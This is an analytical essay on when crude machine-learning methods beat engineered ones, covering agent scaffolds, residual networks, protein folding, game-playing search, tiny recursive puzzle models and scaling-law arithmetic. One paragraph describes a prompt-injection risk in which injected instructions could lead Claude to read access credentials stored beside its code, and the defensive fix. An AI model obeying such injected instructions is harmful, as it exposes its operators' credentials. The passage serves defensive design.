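The ARC-AGI-3 results show that the scaffold matters, but not that it must be elaborate. The Provider Adapter has no planner, no team of agents and no knowledge of the games. It mostly just keeps what the model has already worked out, which makes it close to a crude approach with one addition. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* gives another small example, a prize-winning entry whose best run had all its extra machinery switched off. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its scaffold, compared with an official score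 of 30.16%. That would suggest the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models, but the company ran the test itself and nobody has verified the result.

### Does a scaffold's value expire?

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do alone, and that these go stale as models improve. If so, removing a part should hurt weak models more than strong ones. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested this by switching the parts of one scaffold on and off. They used three sizes of the Nemotron-3 model, plus one from the company Mistral. These are the changes in success on SWE-bench Verified, in percentage points:

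| Part added | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 120B | Nemotron 550B | Mistral 128B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | +11.6 | −2.6 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Special tools as well as a command line | +15.0 | +1.6 | −3.6 | +23.2 |
| Context management, 128,000-token window | +0.4 | +3.8 | +6.0 | +1.2 |
| Context management, 32,000-token window | +11.8 | +30.8 | +49.2 | +51.2 |

The planner fits Anthropic's account well. It reduced the share of runs that the smallest model ended before editing any file from 69% to 28%. The larger models didn't need that help, but the planner cut the largest one's costs by about 30%, mainly by reducing repeated checks after an edit.

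Model strength doesn't fully explain how much special tools help. Among the Nemotron models, the tools help less as size increases and eventually hurt. But the Mistral model, which is about as good as the largest Nemotron at this test, scored 23 points lower without them. On a different benchmark of command-line tasks, the Mistral model scored 7 points higher without them. Habits from training also seem to matter. The smallest Nemotron often failed with only a command line because it kept calling tools that weren't there.

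Within the Nemotron family, the largest model gained the most from context management, which shortens or summarises old material. This is the opposite of what we would see if the benefit expired as models improved. Stronger models work for longer, so they fill the context window and lose more when it overflows. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a similar benefit with a window of only 20,480 tokens, where shortening old results and interrupting stalled work raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. A wider window removes most of the benefit, as the table shows, but people also give stronger models longer jobs, which may fill the wider window too. The stronger model also gained more on ARC-AGI-3, where better memory added 25 points for Sol and 37 for the stronger Astra, though on different sets of games.

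Even here, simply deleting the material was enough. Fan and colleagues tried storing it so that the model could retrieve it later, but most models almost never did, and the feature didn't improve accuracy.

Three sizes of one model are also an imperfect substitute for three generations. The most direct evidence that scaffolds stay useful as models improve comes from Starace (2026). *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tested five models on questions that require searching the web and reading files. Starace predicted that the more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffolds, at 28 points, and its worst was the bare loop.

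That figure excludes attempts that a software fault affected. Counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning to save money, so the planner may have done thinking that the model would normally do itself. The bare loop had a web browser, while the other scaffolds had a search tool, so the tools may account for some of the difference. The study gives good reason to doubt that scaffolds automatically become unnecessary as models improve, but it is weak evidence of how much a planner helps a reasoning model.

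When a part of the scaffold is no longer needed, developers may replace it with another for a harder task. An engineer at Anthropic designed a multi-agent system for building complete applications after simpler scaffolds had stopped improving. Such scaffolds matter for forecasts because they can make an ability available sooner, even if the next model won't need them. o1's contest strategy might have done this if it had chosen its submissions better.

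Strong models can also write some of the scaffold themselves. In a third setup, ARC Prize provided only a place to run code, and Astra wrote its own map readers, search programs and planners for each game. In a maze game, it started with a route finder and later added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.

Other parts of a scaffold limit what the model can do, and those may need to grow. Anthropic used to run code that Claude wrote in the same container as its access credentials, so an attacker who slipped instructions into Claude's input only had to get Claude to read the credentials. Restricting what each credential allowed would have been a simple fix, but it relied on an assumption about what Claude couldn't do with limited access. Anthropic's engineers instead put the credentials out of the code's reach, because that assumption becomes less reliable as models improve.

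## Where has careful engineering won, and was it later simplified?

Parts of a scaffold can become unnecessary as models improve, and so can parts of the model itself. There are cases in image recognition, protein structure, board games and logic puzzles where the crude approach of the time failed or lost to a carefully engineered one. Researchers then tried to find out how much of the winning design they needed.

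### Very deep networks

By 2015 the best image recognition networks had 16 to 30 layers, and greater depth had generally helped, so the obvious next step was to add more layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) tried this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The 18-layer network got 27.94% of the test images wrong, and the 34-layer network 28.54%.

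The deeper network also made more errors on its training images, so the problem wasn't that it had memorised them. A 34-layer network can do everything an 18-layer one can, because 18 of its layers could do the same work while the other 16 passed their input along unchanged. A solution at least as good therefore existed, but training didn't find it.

The best-known obstacle to training deep networks is the vanishing gradient. The gradient for a weight in an early layer is a product with one factor for each later layer. If each of 30 layers contributes a factor of 0.5, the product is 0.5^30, or about one billionth, so the early layer hardly learns. If each factor is 2, the product is about a billion and training becomes unstable.

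Three small changes keep these factors closer to 1:

- **Activations.** An activation is the non-linear function that a layer applies to its output. The older sigmoid function has a slope of at most 0.25, while the newer ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, has a slope of 1 for positive inputs.
- **Initialisation.** Researchers choose the size of the random starting weights so that signals neither grow nor shrink much between layers.
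- **Normalisation.** The network rescales the signals between layers throughout training.

A residual connection, which Google's translation system also used, adds the input *x* to the usual output *F*(*x*), so the slope is 1 plus the slope of *F*. If *F* has a slope of 0.01, thirty plain layers multiply the gradient by 0.01^30, which is effectively zero, while thirty layers with residual connections multiply it by 1.01^30, or about 1.35. Gradients can still grow too large, though. If *F* has a slope of 0.5, the residual layers multiply the gradient by 1.5^30, or about 190,000, so initialisation and normalisation still matter.

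This is the usual explanation of why residual connections work, and *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) repeats it. But He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause of their 34-layer network's trouble, because it already had normalisation and its gradients were a healthy size when they measured them. They guessed that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, although training for three times as long didn't help. They therefore had a remedy that worked before they knew the cause of the problem. Their argument for the remedy was that a layer with nothing useful to add only has to push *F* towards zero, which should be easier than learning to copy its input exactly.

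Residual connections cut the 34-layer network's error to 25.03% but barely changed the 18-layer network's, at 27.88%. They added no weights and almost no computation. A combination of networks with up to 152 layers then won the 2015 ImageNet contest. Giving the connections their own weights lowered the 34-layer error only a little further, to 24.19%. Other researchers developed "highway networks" at about the same time. These used learned gates to control how much of the input each connection passed on, but hadn't shown gains beyond 100 layers.

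This case fits "crude approach with one addition" fairly well, although the plain networks that failed already included the other three changes. With the addition, stacking layers worked again, up to a point. On a small image dataset, a network with 1,202 layers made more test errors than one with 110, which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. In CASP, a contest held every two years, entrants predict structures that haven't been published yet. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round by a wide margin. Several of its parts were designed specifically for proteins:

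- **A multiple sequence alignment** lines up related proteins, often from other species. If two positions tend to change together in evolution, the amino acids there are probably in contact.
- **A pair representation** stores information about every pair of amino acids. A protein with 300 of them has 90,000 ordered pairs.
- **Triangle updates** revise what the network has stored about one pair by looking at a third amino acid. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A can't be more than 11 from C. With 300 amino acids there are 27 million such combinations, so this is expensive.

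AlphaFold 3 (2024) removed some of this machinery. AlphaFold 2 output a single structure directly, whereas AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators, which starts with noise and removes it step by step. But *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that AlphaFold 3 kept the pair representation and a form of triangle update.

Their own model, which they built at Apple, has neither of these, and no sequence alignment. It consists of standard transformer layers and learns by "flow matching", a close relative of diffusion. During training, each atom's true coordinate *x* is mixed with random noise *ε*:

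*x*ₜ = *t* × *x* + (1 − *t*) × *ε*

The network takes *x*ₜ as input and learns to predict *x* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the true coordinates. If the true coordinate is 10, the noise is 2 and *t* is 0.25, the input is 4 and the correct output is 8. To fold a new protein, the network starts from pure noise at *t* = 0 and follows its predictions in small steps to *t* = 1. Many earlier folding networks have a built-in rule that a rotated protein is still the same protein. SimpleFold has to learn this from randomly rotated training examples.

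The main measure of success is the TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match in overall shape. These are average scores on two test sets, of which CASP14 (from the 2020 contest) is the harder:

| Model | CAMEO22, 183 proteins | CASP14, 70 proteins |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |

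SimpleFold comes close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier set but is far behind on the harder one. Both SimpleFold and Meta's ESMFold use a language model trained on protein sequences instead of the alignment, but only ESMFold keeps a pair representation. The two do about equally well, which suggests that the pair machinery is easier to do without than the alignment, though they also differ in their training data.

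Larger versions of SimpleFold did better, with the CASP14 score rising from 0.674 at 360 million parameters to 0.720 at 3 billion. If that rate continued, matching AlphaFold 2 would take a model roughly 300 times larger still. The estimate is very rough, and the largest version also had more training data, but scale alone seems unlikely to close the gap soon.

SimpleFold does better than AlphaFold 2 on a different problem, predicting the range of shapes that a flexible protein can take. AlphaFold 2 isn't well suited to this because it was trained to predict one structure per protein. For proteins that change shape when another molecule binds to them, SimpleFold also beat AlphaFlow, a version of AlphaFold 2 that other researchers retrained to produce varied structures (0.893 against 0.864).

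The simpler model still depended on the engineered one for training data. The largest SimpleFold model trained on about 9 million structures, of which only about 160,000, or less than 2%, came from experiments. The rest were predictions by AlphaFold and ESMFold, and Wang and colleagues kept only those with high confidence scores. Training a medium-sized version on more of these predictions generally improved it.

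AlphaFold 2 also trained partly on predicted structures, but on far fewer, and these were its own predictions. SimpleFold is more like the smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on answers from its best large model. SimpleFold's results show that a plain network can learn much of what the engineered models learned once those models have labelled millions of sequences, but not that a plain network would have worked in 2020, when those labels didn't exist.

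SimpleFold also has some chemistry built in. It groups atoms by amino acid, gets a reference shape for each amino acid from rule-based software, and has an extra training objective for distances between atoms. The protein language model it uses has 3 billion parameters, as many as the largest SimpleFold model itself.

### Board games

Sutton cites Go as a win for search and learning over human knowledge. But AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from records of games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero started from random play, with only the rules and no human games. The same method also mastered chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

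MuZero plans without using the game's rules. AlphaZero's tree search tries a move, applies the rules to get the resulting position, and uses a network to estimate how good that position is. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero instead turns the current position into a list of numbers and learns to predict how a move will change that list. The real game still determines which moves are legal and who won, but MuZero has to learn whatever else it needs to look ahead. It was still superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, and it achieved the best results to date on a collection of Atari video games.

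MuZero is simpler than AlphaZero in that it contains less human knowledge, but more complex in that it needs an extra learned part to replace rules that a programmer could write down in about a page. As a result, it can also be used where nobody can supply the rules in a convenient form. Each step from AlphaGo to MuZero made the method more general, which is a better reason for the changes than simplicity.

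Every version kept tree search. According to the MuZero paper, methods that learn without planning ahead were "far from the state of the art" in chess and Go. The designers removed what was specific to Go and kept the general part, which improves with more computation. This fits Sutton's account well, but a general method isn't necessarily a crude one. A network that picked moves without searching would have been cruder, but in 2019 such programs were much weaker.

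### Small networks for puzzles

In June 2025 Sapient, an AI lab in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million parameters for solving hard Sudokus, large mazes and ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that each follow a new rule. HRM solved 55.0% of the Sudokus and 74.5% of the mazes. The crude alternative, a network of the same size that answers in a single pass, solved none of the Sudokus or mazes.

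HRM is inspired by the brain. One network works quickly on details while another updates a plan more slowly, and the two repeatedly exchange results. An outer loop feeds the result back in for up to 16 rounds of improvement, and during training the model receives a correction after each round. To save memory, HRM calculates gradients for only the last two steps of each round, which its designers justified with a mathematical theorem.

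ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* examines which parts of the model account for its results. HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with the 41% that Sapient had reported on public ones, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Its two brain-inspired networks had attracted the most attention, but replacing them with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score on the public puzzles by at most about 5 points, even though nobody had tuned the replacement. The outer loop mattered far more. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it.

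Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (October 2025) introduced a simplification, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). The model keeps a current answer and some working notes in memory, both stored as numbers. On Sudoku, a single two-layer network updates the notes six times and then the answer once. It does this three times per round for up to 16 rounds, so the network runs up to 336 times on one puzzle.

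A year later Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merged the answer and the notes into one state with a single update rule. They call the result STRM. These are the percentages of puzzles solved, with the ARC-AGI columns referring to public puzzles:

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
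| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 5–7 million | 87.4 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| STRM | 5–7 million | 92.1 | 94.2 | 50.0 | 8.3 |

The last step was smaller than the table suggests. Glass and colleagues found that TRM's training data for mazes contained inconsistent answers. A maze can have several shortest paths, and the test uses a rule to choose one. When the software rotated a maze to create an extra training example, the rotated path no longer followed that rule. With corrected data and a slightly different training recipe, TRM solved 94.5% of the mazes, so STRM's simpler design gained nothing on mazes. On ARC-AGI-2, the difference of half a point is less than one puzzle out of 120.

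#### What the simplifications added

Neither simplification consisted only of removing parts. Jolicoeur-Martineau tested TRM's design choices on Sudoku by reversing them one at a time:

| Change to TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| No averaging of the weights during training | 79.9% |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
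| Gradients for only the last steps, as in HRM | 56.5% |

Using one network and fewer layers made the method simpler, while averaging the weights added a step. The largest gain came from dropping the theorem and calculating gradients through a full cycle of updates. This is simpler to explain but more brute-force, because it takes more memory.

TRM also uses different designs for different puzzles. Its best Sudoku version replaces attention with a plain layer that directly connects all the squares of the grid, but this version solved none of the mazes. The version with attention solved 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudokus.

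Jolicoeur-Martineau had tried merging the answer and the notes too. The score fell to 71.9%, and she reasoned that the model needs both because it would otherwise have to store the answer inside its notes. When Glass and colleagues tried a plain version of the merged design, it solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles. What made it work was a moving average:

new state = (1 − *a*) × old state + *a* × network output

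With *a* = 1/7, each update keeps six-sevenths of the old state. Using this one rate throughout raised the test score to 81.9%. The full design gives each part of the state its own rate, from immediate to very slow, and reads the answer only from the slow parts. Its final score was 91.2%, slightly below the highest score the table shows during training. The earlier experiment fairly tested one way to merge the two, but her explanation suggested that no way would work.

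#### How much these models can do

HRM and TRM are narrower than their ARC-AGI scores suggest. Both receive a puzzle's input grid and an identification number, but not the worked examples that show a person the rule. They learn what each number means by training on the examples beforehand, so they can't attempt a new puzzle without more training. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) gave a trained TRM the wrong identification numbers, and its score dropped from 40% to zero. They also found that 10.75 of those 40 points came from a vote over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle.

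After training, repetition helps less on ARC-AGI than on Sudoku. The same TRM scored 38.25% on ARC-AGI after its first cycle of updates and 40.5% after its last, while STRM's Sudoku score rose from 85.1% with 8 rounds to 96.7% with 64. Similarly, ARC Prize had found that training HRM with many rounds improved even its first attempt on ARC-AGI by more than 15 points.

ARC Prize's 2025 contest also had mixed results for simplicity. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that TRM won the $50,000 first prize for the best paper. The highest score on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles was 24%, about three times TRM's score on the public ones. The team that achieved it generated large amounts of synthetic training data and trained its model further on each test puzzle. General language models were also strong competitors. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's own comparison, xAI's Grok 4 scored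 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1, although the language models she listed for Sudoku and mazes solved none.

### Engineered first, simplified later

TRM shows that a simpler method than HRM would have worked, which supports the claim that simple methods *could* work. But a researcher who had started with simple methods might not have found this one, because there are a great many simple methods and most of them fail.

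Suppose a design has ten removable parts, and six of them are essential. Of the 1,024 possible versions, only 16 work. A researcher who starts with the full design can find the essential parts in ten experiments by removing each part in turn, while one who starts with the bare version and tries each part alone would see ten failures and wouldn't learn which parts matter. Real parts usually make some difference on their own, as TRM's ablations show, so the search is rarely this hard. Still, simplifying a working design is much easier than guessing the simple version in advance.

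The necessary ideas were often already available. Kaiming He and colleagues cite 1990s textbooks describing networks whose input connects directly to their output, and ARC Prize notes that HRM's outer loop resembles the Universal Transformer, a design several years older. Researchers lacked a reason to put enough effort into making a particular idea work on a particular problem. HRM provided that reason, along with a set of hard Sudokus for measuring progress and a training loop that TRM largely kept. AlphaFold also provided millions of training examples.

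The delay before a simpler version appears also varies a lot. TRM followed HRM by four months. AlphaZero came less than two years after AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol. SimpleFold came five years after AlphaFold 2's win and still hasn't matched it on difficult proteins. Experiments with tiny networks take a day or two on a few processors, so anyone can try removing parts, but researchers get far fewer attempts with a large model.

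Deep image networks don't fit the sequence. The crude approach worked up to a certain depth, failed beyond it, and worked again after a small addition, without an elaborate system in between. All four cases are also famous partly because they ended in a success that people could explain. Failed attempts at simplification seldom get their own paper. Jolicoeur-Martineau is unusual in listing several, including one that removed the mechanism that lets TRM move on early from a puzzle during training and made the model much worse.

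## Under what conditions should a crude approach be expected to win?

Removing components from AlphaFold 2 lowered its accuracy on difficult proteins, but removing them from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model raised its scores. Whether built-in structure is worth keeping depends largely on how much data is available and how quickly each method improves with more compute, both of which researchers can measure.

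### Bias and variance

Imagine training the same method many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. Its average squared error has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the method's average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much its predictions change when it is trained on different random samples. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict. A built-in assumption lowers variance by ruling out some solutions. If the assumption is false, it also adds bias that more data won't remove.

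Suppose we want to predict the price of a flat from 100 facts about it. A crude method estimates a weight for every fact, while an engineered one uses only five facts that an estate agent has picked. In ordinary linear regression, with the noise set to 1, the variance is roughly the number of weights divided by the number of past sales. Suppose too that the agent left out some facts that matter slightly, which adds 0.1 of squared bias. Apart from the noise, the errors are:

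| Past sales | Crude method, 100 weights | Engineered method, 5 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 950 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.101 |

The engineered method's error is a quarter of the crude method's at 200 sales and ten times the crude method's at 10,000. If its assumption that the other 95 facts don't affect the price were true, it would have no bias, and its error would be one-twentieth of the crude method's at every sample size. With plenty of data, a false assumption can therefore make the engineered method less accurate than the crude one, while a true assumption still reduces error, but by a smaller absolute amount.

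Some assumptions in physics are exactly true, such as the rule that rotating a system doesn't change how it behaves. A network with this rule built in is called equivariant. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), by Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, compared equivariant and ordinary transformers at predicting how rigid bodies interact. The equivariant transformers needed less data, though ordinary ones could close that gap with enough training on rotated copies of the examples. The equivariant transformers also performed better at every compute budget tested.

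A design built on a true assumption can still lose. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) studied networks that estimate the effect of eddies too small for a flow simulation to show. The equivariant network had the lowest error at every dataset size when the networks received the surrounding flow as input, but it had the highest error when they received only a single point at a time.

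### Slopes and crossing points

For many methods, error falls with compute along a fairly regular curve:

*E* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *E* is the excess error, the error above the lowest level any method could reach, and *C* is compute as a multiple of some starting budget. The constant *a* is the excess error at that budget. The exponent *b* is the slope of the line on a graph with logarithmic axes. When *b* is 0.10, doubling compute cuts the excess error by about 7%.

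If the errors of two methods both fall with compute at a scaling exponent of 0.10, and one method has half the error of the other at equal compute, the worse method needs 2^(1/0.10) = 1,024 times as much compute to match the better one. This ratio is the same at every scale, so giving both methods more compute doesn't eliminate the better one's lead.

For the worse method to catch up, its curve has to be steeper. Suppose the crude method's error is 8 × *C*^(−0.10) and the engineered method's is 4 × *C*^(−0.07):

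| Compute | Crude | Engineered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| 10^5 | 2.53 | 1.79 |
| 10^10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10^12 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The two curves cross where *C*^0.03 = 2, which is at about 10^10 times the starting budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for notable AI models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. At that rate, the crossing is about 16 years away. The wait is very sensitive to the slopes. It is about 12 years if the engineered method's exponent is 0.06 and about 25 if it is 0.08, so anyone who predicts a crossing date from two noisy curves should give a wide range.

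The crude method can also win because the engineered method stops improving. If the engineered method levels off at an error of 2, the crude method reaches that point with about a million times the starting compute, after roughly ten years. A false assumption produces this kind of floor, because the bias remains however much compute is used. Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge helps at first and then levels off is about such floors, and it needn't apply when the knowledge is true.

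### Which innovations change the slope?

Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain this estimate, Gundlach and colleagues first took a small modern Transformer and undid its improvements, such as newer activation functions and normalisation, one at a time. Most of these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

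They then trained three kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each. The oldest was the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The other two were a 2017-style Transformer and a modern one.

| Network | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the excess error |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |
| 2017-style Transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
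| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

Switching from LSTMs to Transformers changed the slope of the scaling curve far more than six years of refinements to the Transformer, which barely changed it. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an excess error of 3.4, and 29 times at 2.5. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers increased efficiency by a factor of 352.

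A change in how developers divided their compute contributed another factor of 3.7, which the team calculated from published formulas and didn't measure. A 2020 recipe had put most of any extra compute into larger models, and the 2022 Chinchilla recipe split it evenly between model size and data. Everything else the team counted contributed a combined factor of about 2.6. Together, the gains multiply to about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

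This supports Sutton's emphasis on methods that scale, but its implications for crude methods are less clear. The Transformer is the cruder design if crudeness means having less built-in knowledge, since it drops the assumption that a reader should take in words in order through a limited memory. But somebody had to invent it, so it isn't crude at all in the sense of being what a researcher would try first. The small refinements are what people have in mind when they call engineering wasted effort. A constant factor of 2.6 matters in a race but hardly matters over a decade, because it is equivalent to about eight months of growth in compute.

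The 2023 figures are extrapolated over roughly five orders of magnitude in compute. Increasing or decreasing the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25% gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860, though the two big changes still account for most of the total. The LSTM may also be a weak baseline because, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

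*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they might have looked for and found different improvements. If so, past results are weak evidence about what clever design can do without more compute.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the 88% may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture of experts, in which only part of the network runs for each word, as a constant factor of two. But Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20 times, which grew with compute.

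#### Are the slopes fixed?

Researchers disagree about whether design can change the scaling exponents of today's language models. Liu and Gore argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) that general features of Transformers fix the exponents, and that details of the design and data affect only the constants. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues report a counterexample in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026). They start training with a shallower network and add layers partway through, which reduced compute by a factor of 1.55 at 10^20 operations and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21. They project a factor of 2.7 at 10^25.

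If the projection is right, adding layers during training is a single small change whose value keeps growing, but by less than a factor of two over a 100,000-fold increase in compute. Treating the exponent as fixed would therefore cause only a small forecasting error. By contrast, the gain from replacing LSTMs more than tripled between the two error levels that Gundlach and colleagues measured directly.

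Poor tuning can also make a constant gain look like a changing one. Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew. Chen and colleagues cite later work in which the advantage stayed at about 40% across scales once the researchers tuned the settings properly for each model size. Real curves also don't always follow a single power law. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists delayed bends and reversals among the exceptions.

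### When the engineered method has the steeper slope

A method with more built-in structure can improve faster with compute than a crude one. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found this when predicting a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. They trained four networks on up to 34 million examples. The exponent relating error to compute was 0.142 for the plain network, which had no symmetry built in, and 0.173, 0.255 and 0.403 for the other three. The network with the most detailed treatment of rotation had the highest exponent. Halving the error takes less than 6 times as much compute with that network and about 130 times as much with the plain one.

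The networks differed in other ways too, so symmetry may not explain the whole difference. But giving the best design a more detailed treatment of rotation also steepened its curve. Two simpler ways of training the plain network to handle rotation, using rotated copies and penalising inconsistent answers, did not change its slope.

This result is a serious problem for Sutton's advice to leave symmetries out, and it fits Cranmer's guess that learning them from data could take impractical amounts of compute. It is not decisive, because every model had to fit on one graphics processor. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left out standard transformers after finding them unstable on this task, so the plain network was not the one most researchers would scale up today.

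### A crude method that overtakes

The clearest measured crossing in the other direction comes from web text, which developers normally filter heavily before training to remove spam, repetition and broken pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared five filters with no filter on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The loosest filter kept about half the sample and the strictest kept 2.1%.

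The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute and the best with the most compute. It did best only when models had at least 330 million parameters and read the text many times. A model with 15 million parameters looked unlikely ever to benefit from removing most of the filters. The best result came from a model with a billion parameters, more than there were tokens in the sample, so parameter count is a poor guide to variance in large networks.

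The reason is that a filter removes useful information along with the bad text. A small model has little capacity, so it is better to train it on good text, but a large one can also learn from the rest. Mohri and colleagues even added pages with the words in random order, and the larger models improved.

They predict that dropping the filter could become the best choice for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens at around 10^30 operations. Forethought puts the largest training runs today at 10^26. If they grow 4.1 times a year, they will reach 10^30 in six or seven years, and until then a developer should keep filtering. However, the prediction extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and the comparison at larger sizes covered only one of the five filters.

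Chen and colleagues found that extra structure can help under the same shortage of text. They trained models for ten passes over 100 million tokens. Running the same block of layers several times in a row, which adds depth without adding weights, matched the best loss of a carefully tuned standard model with 2.2 times less compute. So when text is short relative to compute, it can help both to stop discarding data and to add structure that limits overfitting, and only the first of these favors a crude approach.

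These results also show that a small trial can mislead. A small experiment on web text would have favoured the strictest filters, but a larger one would have reversed the ranking. Testing at several sizes and comparing how quickly each approach improves is much more informative than testing at one size.

### The argument from moving parts

Another argument for crude methods is that elaborate ones have more ways to fail. If a system needs all ten of its parts to work, and each works independently with probability 0.9, the chance that the system works is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

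The arithmetic is right for someone who builds the whole system once and never tests a part. If engineers can test each part separately and have one alternative ready for each, the chance that a given part works rises to 0.99, and the chance that the whole system works rises to 0.99^10, or about 90%. If they can't test the parts but can try five complete designs that fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 88%. Designs by the same team often fail for a shared reason, so the real figure would be lower.

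A method with ten reliable parts and a 35% chance that they all work is still more likely to succeed than a crude method whose one part has a 20% chance of working. Crude methods also have parts that people forget to count, such as the data pipeline and the settings that keep a large training run stable.

The argument for a crude approach is strongest when only a full-scale run can show whether a part works, since nobody can afford many of those runs. It is also strong when parts interfere with each other, and there is some evidence of this from language models. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from several improvements separately, and the product of those gains was 21.7. Using all the improvements together gave an actual gain of 7.9 over the LSTM. The improvements overlapped a good deal, but the combination still worked better than any one of them alone.

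Improvements of different kinds may interfere less. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of seven model recipes and seven text collections published from 2019 to 2025. A sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the text explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, so the benefit of a better recipe mostly didn't depend on the text. At their largest budget, 10^19 operations, better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better recipes 3.7. They warn that this probably understates the value of the recipes, which may have helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

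Most of the parts in these studies made the system somewhat better, and adding more had diminishing returns, so it is often wrong to treat a part as simply working or not working. Multiplying the probabilities that each part works suits a rocket, where one failed valve can destroy the whole vehicle, better than a training recipe.

### No free lunch and Occam's razor

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that if every possible world is equally likely, all learning methods have the same error rate, on average, on cases they haven't seen. Suppose four squares are each black or white, and we have seen three of them. Of the 16 possible colourings, two match what we have seen, and they differ in the colour of the fourth square. If all 16 are equally likely, every method will guess the fourth square correctly half the time. With *k* possible answers instead of two, every method's average error rate is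 (*k* − 1)/*k*.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about have a lot of structure in common and that neural networks are well suited to it, so one general method can do well on most of them. People often cite the no free lunch theorem to argue instead for a special method in each field, but the theorem assumes that all possible worlds are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) calls this assumption absurd, because it implies that after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue.

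A weaker result does apply to the real world. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains that for any learning algorithm, there are situations in which it fails and another succeeds. Every method, crude or engineered, relies on assumptions, so success with text doesn't guarantee success with, say, gene activity. Because this applies to both kinds of method, the result gives no reason to prefer either.

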